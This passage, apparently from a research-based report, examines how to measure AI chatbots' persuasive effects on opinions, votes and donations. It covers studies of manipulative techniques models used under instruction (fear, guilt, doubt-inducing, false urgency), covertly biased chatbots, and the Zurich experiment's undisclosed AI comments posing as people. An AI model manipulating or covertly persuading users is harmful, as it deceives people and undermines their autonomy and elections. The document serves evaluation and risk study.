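GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. The standard errors are between 2 and 6 percentage points, so the exact order is uncertain, but the drop is probably real because GPT-4.1 showed a similar one in the first experiment. An evaluator who tested only with the best prompt from the *Science* paper would have concluded that GPT-5 was the least persuasive model.

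The reason is unclear. When Chen and colleagues had a language model rate the transcripts for ten strategies, GPT-5 with the plain prompt stood out for urging people to act, for instance by calling their representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with more of this urging, while citing sources and numbers made no difference. But a chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the person already sounds convinced, so this is weak evidence that the suggestion changed anyone's opinion. It is safer to test every model with several prompts than to assume that last year's best prompt still works.

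### Models against expert persuaders

An effect of 9 or 14 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could do in the same conversation. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured the persuasive effects of both AI systems and skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI, and the control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic.

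The AI models moved opinions by about 14 points on average. Ordinary people recruited online moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers in the researchers' 1,154-person tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, even though they chose the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the models' average. The models' lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten issues.

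The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Their effect afterwards was 9.7 points, which isn't clearly better than before. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the same level as the coached debaters'. Its fact-checkable claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12.

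Message length is therefore also part of the elicitation. A test that capped replies at 50 words would have made these models look about 4 points less persuasive than they are in an open chat window. But the short-reply figure may be more relevant if the concern is persuasion by text message.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 17 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6 pence. The 11-pence difference is fairly certain, with a confidence interval from 6 to 15 pence. The headline claim that AI was nearly three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from nothing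 to 13 pence. Having to type may also have hampered the canvassers more than Claude, since they normally speak to people.

Giving away part of a £1 bonus is real behaviour, but it costs very little. A model with a large effect on opinions also may not have a large effect on actions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier research in which the two effects were uncorrelated. For the donation experiment, they replaced the general information prompt with one about what each donation achieves. An evaluator who cares about behaviour would have to measure it directly.

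### Why results differ between studies

These recent results seem to conflict with *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. It combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The combined Hedges' g was 0.02 in the AI's favour. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On a scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a g of 0.02 is half a point.

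Much of the conflict between findings comes from the age of the models tested. The literature search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 estimates came from single written messages, where a model can't answer objections. The human persuaders also varied, and few of the studies used anyone comparable to a champion debater.

Results also vary widely around the average. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies and the rest is due to chance. The model, the format (single message or conversation) and the topic did not account for these differences individually, but together they explained 82% of the variation between studies.

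That 82% is weak evidence. Hölbling and colleagues warn that a statistical model with so many terms and only 12 data points may be fitting noise. One result supports their warning, since the model rates GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as more persuasive than GPT-4, relative to humans. The data also can't separate the three explanations, because all five GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 estimates come from single messages and all three Claude estimates come from conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health.

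Evaluators can't rank models by comparing effects from different papers, because a gap between two models could come from differences in topic or format.

### Whether models differ enough to separate

Frontier models have similar effects even when tested in the same experiment. The four commercial models that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared in 2025 had effects between 8.6 and 11.8 points, a range of about 3. Smaller gaps take many more participants to detect. With an unexplained standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier example, an experiment needs roughly 3,500/d² people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d points. That is about 400 people per model for a 3-point gap and 3,500 for a 1-point gap.

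A low-cost screen has to predict these effects without measuring them, which is harder. Suppose its predictions are typically off by 2 points, which would be very good. It would rank the March 2025 GPT-4o above the small Llama model, whose effect was about 6 points, 98% of the time. It would rank GPT-4o above its own August 2024 version 87% of the time, and above GPT-4.5 only 67% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Such a screen could identify weak models but would often rank strong ones in the wrong order.

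The prompt can also matter more than the choice of model. Switching prompts changed GPT-5's effect by 9 percentage points, while the best and worst models in that experiment differed by 7 points on average. For frontier models, screening combinations of model, prompt and training may make more sense than giving each model one score.

These figures could change, since the last experiment ended in May 2026 and none tested the models released since. All the experiments paid people to take part, and it is unclear how many would sit through a long political argument with a chatbot without payment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues expect the relative effects of prompts and training to carry over to other groups better than the absolute sizes do. That would help with ranking, but a cut-off in points depends on the absolute size.

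With Heron's cut-off of 4 points, all four commercial models in the 2025 comparison are high-effect models, so a perfect screen would refer all four for election studies and wouldn't reduce the number of studies. The evaluator could raise the cut-off to 10 points, which would put GPT-4.5 just above it and Grok-3 just below, but a different prompt could then move either model to the other side of the cut-off.

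## Measuring effects on votes and election results

Heron's conversation experiment measured opinions about a policy. An evaluator who wants to know whether Heron could change an election has to measure outcomes well beyond opinions, up to the official count, and the evidence gets weaker at each step.

### From preference to result

Suppose Heron talks with people about two candidates for governor, Ruiz and Bell, and argues for Ruiz. The evaluator could look for an effect on any of these outcomes:

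| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What they learn about one person |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate preference | A rating from 0 (Bell) to 100 (Ruiz) | What the person says they prefer |
| Stated vote intention | "Who would you vote for today?" | What the person says they would do |
| Reported vote | A survey after the election | What the person says they did |
| Recorded turnout | Official lists of who voted | Whether the person voted, but not for whom |
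| Election result | The official count | Nothing |

Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to Heron or not, then compare the two groups on any of the first four outcomes. They can't do this with the election result, because the count doesn't separate the votes of people who talked to Heron from everyone else's. They could randomise whole voting districts and compare the counts, but they would have to keep Heron out of half the districts, which is difficult with a chatbot that anyone can open on a phone.

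An effect on one outcome may not carry over to the next. A voter whose rating of Ruiz rises from 20 to 30 probably still votes for Bell. Another voter might switch to Ruiz in September and back to Bell by November. Some people who stay at home tell interviewers that they voted. Researchers can check such claims in the United States, where states keep lists of who voted.

### Experiments in three national elections

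The most direct evidence on votes comes from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. They ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election (2,306 people), the 2025 Canadian federal election (1,530) and the 2025 Polish presidential election (2,118). Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100, stated how likely they were to vote and for whom, and then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of the two candidates. In the US, the researchers also told the chatbot to encourage that candidate's supporters to vote and discourage opponents from voting.

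The American conversations lasted about six minutes on average. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters almost four points towards her, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), while in Canada and Poland opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. Effects on stated votes followed the same pattern. This table shows how many more people in every 100 said they would vote for a candidate after talking to that candidate's chatbot rather than the opponent's:

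| Election | Chatbot's candidate | Difference (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| US | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These differences overstate the effect of a single chatbot because they compare two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. Comparing people's answers before and after the conversation gives smaller figures. Stated votes for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and stated votes for Trump rose by 1.4 points among people who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. These figures may include changes that would have happened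 anyway, because they aren't compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation.

David Rand, one of the researchers, gave AFP switching rates of about 1 in 25 for the US and roughly 1 in 10 for Canada and Poland. His US rate is higher than the American before-and-after gains, which are closer to 1 in 50 for Harris and 1 in 70 for Trump. It may cover only people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate, as the 10-point figures for Canada and Poland do. Vote forecasts that use these rates should apply them only to such opponents.

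The effects on turnout were smaller and less consistent. In the US, the chatbots raised the stated likelihood of voting among their candidate's supporters by about 2.5 points, but had no clear effect on the opponents they tried to discourage from voting. More than half of the American participants had already put their likelihood at 100%, which left little room for an increase. In Canada, the chatbots didn't clearly raise supporters' likelihood of voting overall, and in Poland only the chatbot promoting Trzaskowski did.

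About a third of the effect on Americans' candidate preferences remained after 41 days. That is unusually durable for political persuasion, but if an election is six weeks away, an evaluator who measures only the immediate effect would overstate the effect on election day by a factor of about three.

The effect also depended heavily on the contest. In a smaller experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, with 501 people in Massachusetts, opinions moved by 10 to 23 points depending on the group. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that more facts made little difference. If so, a model that barely changes opinions in a presidential race could have a much larger effect on a ballot measure or a local race.

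We can learn little from the experiments about which models are most dangerous. The researchers used three models in Canada and two in Poland and found no significant differences in persuasiveness. But they tested each model in Canada on only about 500 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot told to avoid facts, so they could have missed moderate differences.

### Objections from the referees

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies under the paper's earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One referee doubted that two or three points on a 100-point scale matter in an election where voters hear many competing messages. Another noted that a partisan who drops from 100 to 98 will vote the same way and asked how many people had switched.

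Lin and colleagues replied with the results on stated votes, which show that some people changed sides. In the US experiment, however, this analysis was exploratory (the researchers hadn't committed to it in advance), so the result closest to an actual vote has weaker support than the result on candidate preference.

The first referee also counted more than 40 statistical models in the supplement and warned that some results would look significant by chance. Lin and colleagues objected that they had registered only one or two main outcomes for each experiment, and that correcting for multiple tests changes an effect's significance but not its size. The published supplement still reports corrected values, and the US effects on stated votes remain significant.

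The objection about who took part is harder to answer. People who join survey panels and agree to talk to an AI may be easier to persuade than people who don't. Lin and colleagues accept this, and add that getting voters to talk to a campaign's chatbot would be a major challenge, especially opposition supporters, whose views it changes most. About 6% of the American participants left during the conversation, at similar rates for both chatbots, so the comparison between the chatbots is fair, though the participants may still not be typical of voters.

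The effects were also larger among people who trusted AI, smaller among people involved in politics, and apparently smaller among older people. Older and more politically involved people are more likely to vote, so the average effect in a survey is probably larger than the average effect among people who vote.

The referees also wanted evidence of effects on behaviour, such as turnout or donations. Lin and colleagues had told participants its purpose before the election so that the experiment wouldn't influence their votes.

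### Persuasion under campaign conditions

Field experiments on ordinary campaigning provide a benchmark for how much persuasion lasts outside a survey. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on contact such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Its best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in a general election was zero. Contact did have an effect when it took place long before election day and researchers measured the outcome immediately, but the effect faded. The largest effects in Lin and colleagues' experiments were also measured immediately, so they are compatible with a very small effect on election day.

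Comparisons with advertising can make the chatbots sound more powerful than they are. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Rand says the American conversations had three to four times the effect of a standard political ad. But he and his colleagues sent the referees a revised paper that describes the American effects as not much larger than those of ads. Both descriptions can be true because ads have such small effects. If an ad moves people by one point, a chatbot that is three times as effective moves them by only two points more.

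Campaigns that use AI text messages have difficulty finding people willing to talk. A partner at Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts in the 2026 midterm campaign and held over 35,000 conversations, or about 12 for every 1,000 texts. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more, so some of the few people who reply may interact with a chatbot for far longer than participants in a six-minute experiment do.

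These chatbots also differ from the ones in the experiments. Another supplier, Convos.ai, restricts its chatbot to material from the campaign, such as speeches and press releases. Some campaigns use the conversations mainly to learn what voters care about. Testing a model with web search and instructions to be as persuasive as possible could therefore overstate its effect when a campaign uses it.

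#### Persuasion during ordinary use

A chatbot could avoid having to attract people's attention by slipping arguments into conversations they start for their own reasons. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

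Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from a single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation.

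This is strong evidence that persuasion can be much larger in a survey than in ordinary use, because the same experiment measured both. The reason is less certain. If the policy rarely came up, the hidden chatbot may have had few chances to argue, and a topic that people raise more often could produce a larger effect. The 0.034 estimate is also imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size and the first and last ratings correlated at 0.8, the margin of error would be about 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate. The experiment also measured opinion on a policy, which may be easier or harder to change than a vote.

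#### The cost of a persuaded voter

Getting voters' attention also accounts for much of the cost of persuading them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods, as reported by Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Both AI figures include the cost of reaching people. Generating the messages costs very little, but the campaign still has to get each voter to take part, so the total saving is only 25% to 52%.

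The cost per vote depends on what counts as a persuaded voter. If the estimate counts people as persuaded immediately after the conversation, but only a third of the changes last and 65% of those people vote, then $48 per persuaded voter becomes about $220 per vote, and $75 becomes about $350. Estimates for traditional methods would need the same kind of correction before anyone could compare the two.

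### Why voter studies need so many people

Suppose Heron changes 3 stated votes in every 100, and a third of the change lasts until election day. The evaluator then has to detect a difference of one percentage point in reported votes between people who talked to Heron and people who didn't.

For a two-group comparison, with an 80% chance of detecting the effect and the usual 5% two-sided test, the number of people needed in each group is about:

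n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. When half of people vote for each candidate, individual votes, counted as 0 or 100, have a standard deviation of 50 points. Detecting a one-point effect therefore takes about 39,200 people per group. Detecting a four-point shift on a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 takes about 610 per group. The vote study needs 64 times as many people because its effect is a quarter of the size and its standard deviation is twice as large. This makes the ratio of standard deviation to effect eight times as large, and the formula squares that ratio.

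At an assumed $5 per participant, the opinion study would cost about $6,100 and the vote study about $392,000. A vote study comparing five models with one shared control group would require about 235,000 people and cost nearly $1.2 million.

Asking people before the conversation how they intend to vote can reduce these numbers. In the American experiment, this cut the standard error of the difference between the chatbots from about 2 percentage points to about 0.7. With the same precision per participant, an evaluator could detect a one-point change in stated votes with roughly 4,000 people per group. The reduction is smaller by election day because people change their minds for other reasons and some don't answer the final survey.

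A field experiment can need far more people. Suppose a campaign texts a random half of its list, and Heron raises turnout by 4 percentage points among the 1.7% who reply. The average effect on everyone texted is then only 0.07 points. Detecting that in official turnout records would take about 8.5 million people per group, more than the number of voters in many states.

A better design is to text everyone and randomise only those who reply, giving half a persuasive conversation and half a neutral one, so that both groups consist of people willing to talk. The researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group, which means texting about 290,000 people at the same reply rate. This design estimates the effect on people who reply. Multiplying that effect by the reply rate gives the effect on the whole list.

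Elections also happen on fixed dates. A company that releases a model in January can't measure the model's effect on votes in a November election until ten months later, and by then it may have replaced the model. Lin and colleagues ran their American experiment in 2024 and published it in December 2025, after companies had released several newer models.

### Ethical limits

Accurately measuring effects on votes conflicts with protecting the election. If Lin and colleagues had waited until after the vote to explain the experiment to participants, they could have asked them whom they had voted for, but the experiment might also have changed some of those votes.

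The risk of changing the result was small with 2,306 people in a presidential election, but it is larger in a study with enough people to detect a small effect. If 39,200 people talk to Heron and one in every 100 switches from the opponent to Heron's candidate, the candidate gains 392 votes and the opponent loses 392. This moves the margin by 784 votes, more than the 537 by which George W. Bush won Florida in 2000. Researchers can reduce the risk by having half the chatbots argue for each candidate, as Lin and colleagues did, so that most of the effects cancel out. They can also avoid close races, although effects matter most there.

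Asking for consent can also affect what researchers learn, because people who know they are in an experiment may pay more attention than they would at home. But studying people without telling them can do serious harm. Over several months ending in 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers didn't tell users that an AI had written the comments. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experiences, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers used another model to guess personal details, such as the user's age and politics, from the user's earlier posts.

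The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after the researchers had finished collecting data, and they objected publicly. The researchers then decided not to publish their results formally. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments' persuasive tactics, lists the original study as an anonymous extended abstract that circulated through the website Retraction Watch.

The setting was more realistic than a paid survey, because users had come to argue and didn't know that anyone was studying them. But that realism depended on deceiving people about who was talking to them. Covert experiments on voters would have the same ethical problem and could also affect an election. The study's main outcome was whether users gave a comment the forum's marker for changing their view, not how they voted, and people who ask strangers to challenge an opinion may be unusually willing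 to change it.

### From conversations to a margin

To estimate the effect on an election result, an evaluator has to combine several quantities. For example, in a state with 5 million eligible voters, a campaign's chatbot might talk to 200,000 different people, all of whom start out preferring the other candidate.

- If 1 in 25 switches, 8,000 people change sides.
- If a third of the switches last, about 2,670 people still support the new candidate on election day.
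- If 65% of them vote, the candidate gains about 1,730 votes.
- Each of these votes also comes off the opponent's total, so the margin moves by about 3,500.

With 65% turnout, 3.25 million people vote in the state, and 3,500 votes are about 0.11% of the total. That could decide a very close race, but few statewide races are that close.

The estimate changes in direct proportion to both reach and switching. This table keeps persistence and turnout the same:

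| Opponents reached | 1 in 50 switches | 1 in 25 switches | 1 in 10 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 430 votes (0.01 points) | 870 (0.03) | 2,200 (0.07) |
| 200,000 | 1,700 (0.05) | 3,500 (0.11) | 8,700 (0.27) |
| 1,000,000 | 8,700 (0.27) | 17,300 (0.53) | 43,300 (1.33) |

A campaign that relied on text messages alone would have difficulty reaching even the middle row. If it texted all 5 million eligible voters and 1.7% replied, it would have 85,000 conversations. If everyone who replied started as an opponent and 1 in 25 switched, the margin would move by about 1,500 votes. In practice, many who reply would already support the candidate.

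A popular chatbot with a hidden bias could have more influence than the campaign chatbot in the first example, despite a much smaller effect on each user. Suppose a million people in the state use one, half of them oppose its preferred candidate, and it persuades 1 in 100 of those opponents to switch to its candidate, the same rate at which Kalla's hidden chatbot changed answers on the policy question. If 65% of them vote, the margin moves by 6,500 votes, or 0.2 points, which is nearly twice the effect of the campaign chatbot. This estimate is not reduced further to account for fading, because Kalla measured the effect after eight weeks of use.

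That comparison is speculative, since the one-point effect is uncertain and concerned a policy rather than a candidate. It also assumes that someone tampers, undetected, with a chatbot that a million people use. But it shows why Kalla's small result doesn't rule out an effect on elections.

Both examples leave out supporters whom a chatbot persuades to vote. Each such supporter adds one vote to the margin, while a person who switches sides changes it by two.

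### The dispute over real-world effects

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first after chatbots had outperformed expert persuaders in experiments. Tadepalli argues that AI had no visible influence on them, though it should have if it were as persuasive as the experiments suggest. Campaigns and other groups spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. Democrats won heavily, and polls had underestimated them by about four points in key races. If AI messages had persuaded many people late in the campaign, Tadepalli would have expected Republicans to do better than their polls.

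The ads are weak evidence about the conversations tested in the experiments, because most were pictures or videos, which can't answer a viewer's objections. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes two AI ads that attacked Democratic candidates. One showed Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that celebrated the September 11 attacks, and the other showed James Talarico defacing a Bible. Both candidates won. Many of the ads showed scenes too absurd to believe, and voters may have seen them as manipulative. Their failure suggests that AI can't make a bad ad persuasive.

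The poll results also can't show whether AI had a small effect. Polls can miss by several points because of who answers them or who turns out. A four-point error would hide a chatbot's effect on a race whether it was 0.11 points or 1.33 points, the largest figure in the table above. Republicans might have done slightly worse without any AI messages, but nobody can observe that election. The results are evidence against claims that AI gave the party that used it most an advantage of five or ten points.

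Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Before the midterms, the analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X attracted attention mostly from one another. But investigators can assess only the operations they find, and Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts may have gone unnoticed.

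Simon accepts that AI can persuade people and argues that getting their attention is harder. This fits the evidence better than a claim that laboratory persuasion disappears in the real world. Few voters answer campaign texts, and the known foreign accounts had few real readers, so neither shows what happens when a voter has a long political conversation with a chatbot. Tadepalli's explanation also relies on attention, since people in experiments volunteer for long conversations, unlike people online. He adds that participants may hold weak views and trust the AI by default. If so, the effect would be smaller outside experiments even among people who do listen.

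Getting voters' attention may be less of an obstacle when they start the conversation with a chatbot. Marketplace describes a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area who found that chatbots often gave uncertain answers about whether the office existed. He responded by creating profiles of himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia. In a Scottish election, a chatbot invented a candidate. Mistakes like these could change votes without any attempt to persuade, so a persuasion test could miss them.

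Campaigns could provide much better evidence by running the experiment described above, in which researchers randomise only the people who reply. Vector's 35,000 conversations would be enough for two groups of 17,500 people, which would let researchers detect a change in recorded turnout of about 1.5 percentage points. Later surveys could measure reported votes. The campaign could not try to persuade half of the people who answered its texts.

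## How well cheap tests predict effects on people

Until campaigns run experiments like that, most evaluators will have to judge models by something cheaper to measure than votes. They need to know the cheap test's predictive validity, which is how well screen scores predict the results of the confirmatory study. The screen score is a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure in place of the one that matters because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. Heron's 62% success rate with a simulated listener is a surrogate for its effect on people's opinions, which is itself a surrogate for its effect on votes, and evaluators need separate evidence for each link.

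### Why correlation isn't enough

A well-known warning about surrogates comes from heart medicine. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many survivors drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned about 1,500 of these patients to a drug (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate, extra heartbeats, but more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

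The correlation between extra beats and death was real, but the drugs also harmed the heart in ways that a count of extra beats didn't show. In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a criterion that excludes such surrogates. It requires a surrogate to account for the treatment's whole effect on the real outcome. Once a doctor knows how many extra beats a patient has, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the doctor's estimate of the risk of death. In CAST it would have changed the estimate a lot, because a patient whose extra beats had stopped was in more danger if a drug had stopped them.

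Once an evaluator knows a model's screen score, knowing which model it is should not change the forecast of its effect on people. A high correlation among past models doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that across 50 models, those that use more manipulative techniques also persuade people more, with a correlation of 0.8. A company then trains its model Heron to avoid appeals to guilt and fear, and the share of its messages that use manipulative techniques drops from 30% to 5%. If those appeals weren't what persuaded people, Heron still has a 5-point effect, but it now passes the screen. The correlation held for the older models because nobody had trained them to score low.

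A screen can be useful without meeting Prentice's criterion exactly, since it only has to put most high-effect models above the threshold. Evaluators can still use the criterion to check any screen by asking what could change a model's effect on people without changing its score.

### Manipulative techniques and their effects

In Google DeepMind's manipulation study, as in CAST, the researchers deliberately raised a cheap measure and checked whether the human results rose too. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. They tested only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, and Google had published some of the results when it released the model. In the policy experiments, participants considered a national issue. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the US version, between a steady fund and a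 risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

The researchers split participants about equally between the information cards and the model's two sets of instructions, with and without explicit orders to manipulate. In the policy conversations, a judge model looked for eight techniques:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
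- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit instructions and in 8.8% without them.

More than tripling the rate of manipulation had no clear effect on the policy results. The researchers measured whether participants became more confident in a view they already held, switched sides, agreed to sign a petition, or donated part of a bonus. The model did better than the cards on the first three, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two sets of instructions.

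The study could still have missed a moderate difference. If participants were split evenly across topics and conditions, each policy condition had about 1,100 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6 percentage points in an outcome that half of people show. Each measure of belief covered only some of the participants, because people who already held the model's position couldn't switch to it, so the study could have missed a gap of 8 points in those measures.

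Explicit instructions did make a difference in finance, where they led more people to become surer of a view the model promoted, and in health, where they led more people to switch sides. Akbulut and colleagues counted techniques only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the judge against human labels, so it is unknown whether the extra persuasion in finance and health came with extra manipulation.

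Results also differed by technique. In policy conversations, participants were less likely to shift toward the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned others or made participants doubt their surroundings. If this pattern is real, a total count of techniques combines some that help persuade people with others that backfire.

The pattern may be due to chance, because the researchers didn't correct these correlations for the number of tests. It is also unclear what causes what. A model may turn to fear or guilt because the participant is already resisting. Such conversations would tend to end with little persuasion even if the appeals helped slightly.

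In policy dialogues, the model used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones, under both sets of instructions. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. An evaluator therefore can't apply a threshold set on simulated dialogues to transcripts of conversations with people.

#### Results that didn't carry over

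The model's advantage over the cards was largest in finance, smaller in policy and smallest in health. Without explicit instructions, the model was worse than the health cards at strengthening people's beliefs. This may be partly because the health cards, which posed as focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. An evaluator who tested only health would have badly underestimated the model's effect in finance.

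Results also differed by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 were significant, but more than half of the comparisons between the UK and the US were not. These tests compare how often each outcome occurred, not how much the model added to the effect of the cards, so some of the difference may arise because people in one country are more willing to sign petitions or give up a bonus, regardless of who asks.

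Even so, the Indian results show the risk of measuring opinions instead of actions. In health and policy, Indian participants were more likely than the others to commit to an action but less likely to become surer of their view. Forecasting behaviour from belief change would have ranked the countries in the wrong order.

Akbulut and colleagues tested only one model, so their study can't measure how well a cheap test predicts which models affect people most. They found that new instructions can greatly increase how many manipulative techniques a model uses without clearly changing its effect on people. When different models are compared, those that manipulate most might still be the most persuasive.

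### Simulated voters compared with real people

No published study appears to report how well automated persuasion scores predict effects on people across a range of models. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, which reviews 30 automated methods from 27 papers, examines how some of them compared with human judgements. Dementaviciute and colleagues summarise the review as finding that automated scores agree well with people when the test rates arguments, but that the evidence is mixed when the test measures changes in belief or behaviour. In one of their own tests, the judge model picked the same winner as human raters in 77% of 211 comparisons between written arguments. That is useful evidence about how well the model judges arguments, but people can prefer one argument to another without being persuaded by either.

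The closest thing to a validation study is in the July 2025 edition of Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports results for nine models that argued with both people and simulated voters. The 8,913 human participants each discussed three of nine topics, such as nuclear power and a ban on disposable plastic. They rated their agreement from 1 to 10, talked with a model that argued against their starting view, and rated it again. The researchers used o4-mini to simulate voters on the same topics, with starting opinions drawn from those of the human participants. Both versions counted a conversation as a success if the rating moved towards the persuading model's side at all.

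The table gives each model's two success rates and its score on MMLU-Pro, a standard test of knowledge and reasoning that does not measure persuasion.

| Model | Success with people | Success with simulated voter | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63.1% | 93.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% | 81.5% |
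| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 87.0% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2% | 61.8% | 73.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2% | 66.4% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% | 71.3% |

The researchers describe the two trends as similar but don't report a correlation. The correlation calculated from their published success rates is 0.51 (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.88). The simulated voter correctly identified the most and least persuasive models, but it ranked GPT-4o second, while the human results ranked it eighth. Sampling error in the human results can't explain a difference that large. If the conversations were evenly spread, each model had nearly 3,000, for a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

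The simulated voter test also misranked o4-mini, which came eighth with the simulated voter but fourth with people. A plausible explanation is that o4-mini was arguing with a copy of itself. Without o4-mini, the correlation rises to 0.66. Dementaviciute and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a listener that was not among the models they tested.

The Shanghai researchers also ran a test on different topics, in which the simulated voter only had to declare support or opposition at the end. For the same nine models, its scores correlated at 0.65 with success among people. The test that copied the human experiment did no better, with a correlation of 0.51, although nine models are too few to tell whether the two tests really differ.

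MMLU-Pro predicted success among people better than either, with a correlation of 0.80. Even scores on a test of following instructions had a correlation of 0.61. Nine models are again too few to establish that a knowledge test is the better predictor. But companies run knowledge tests on every model anyway, so a persuasion screen is worth running only if it improves on the predictions those tests already provide. These results don't suggest that the simulated voter improves on them.

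#### The 60% warning line

The researchers set an early-warning level for persuasion, or "yellow line", at a 60% success rate. With the simulated voter, 8 of 10 models crossed it in the test that matched the human experiment, and 20 of the 23 models and settings crossed it in the support-or-oppose test. In the human experiment, only Claude 4 Sonnet crossed it. The researchers place most models in the warning zone because, they say, the models influence humans effectively, but that fits the simulated results much better than the human ones.

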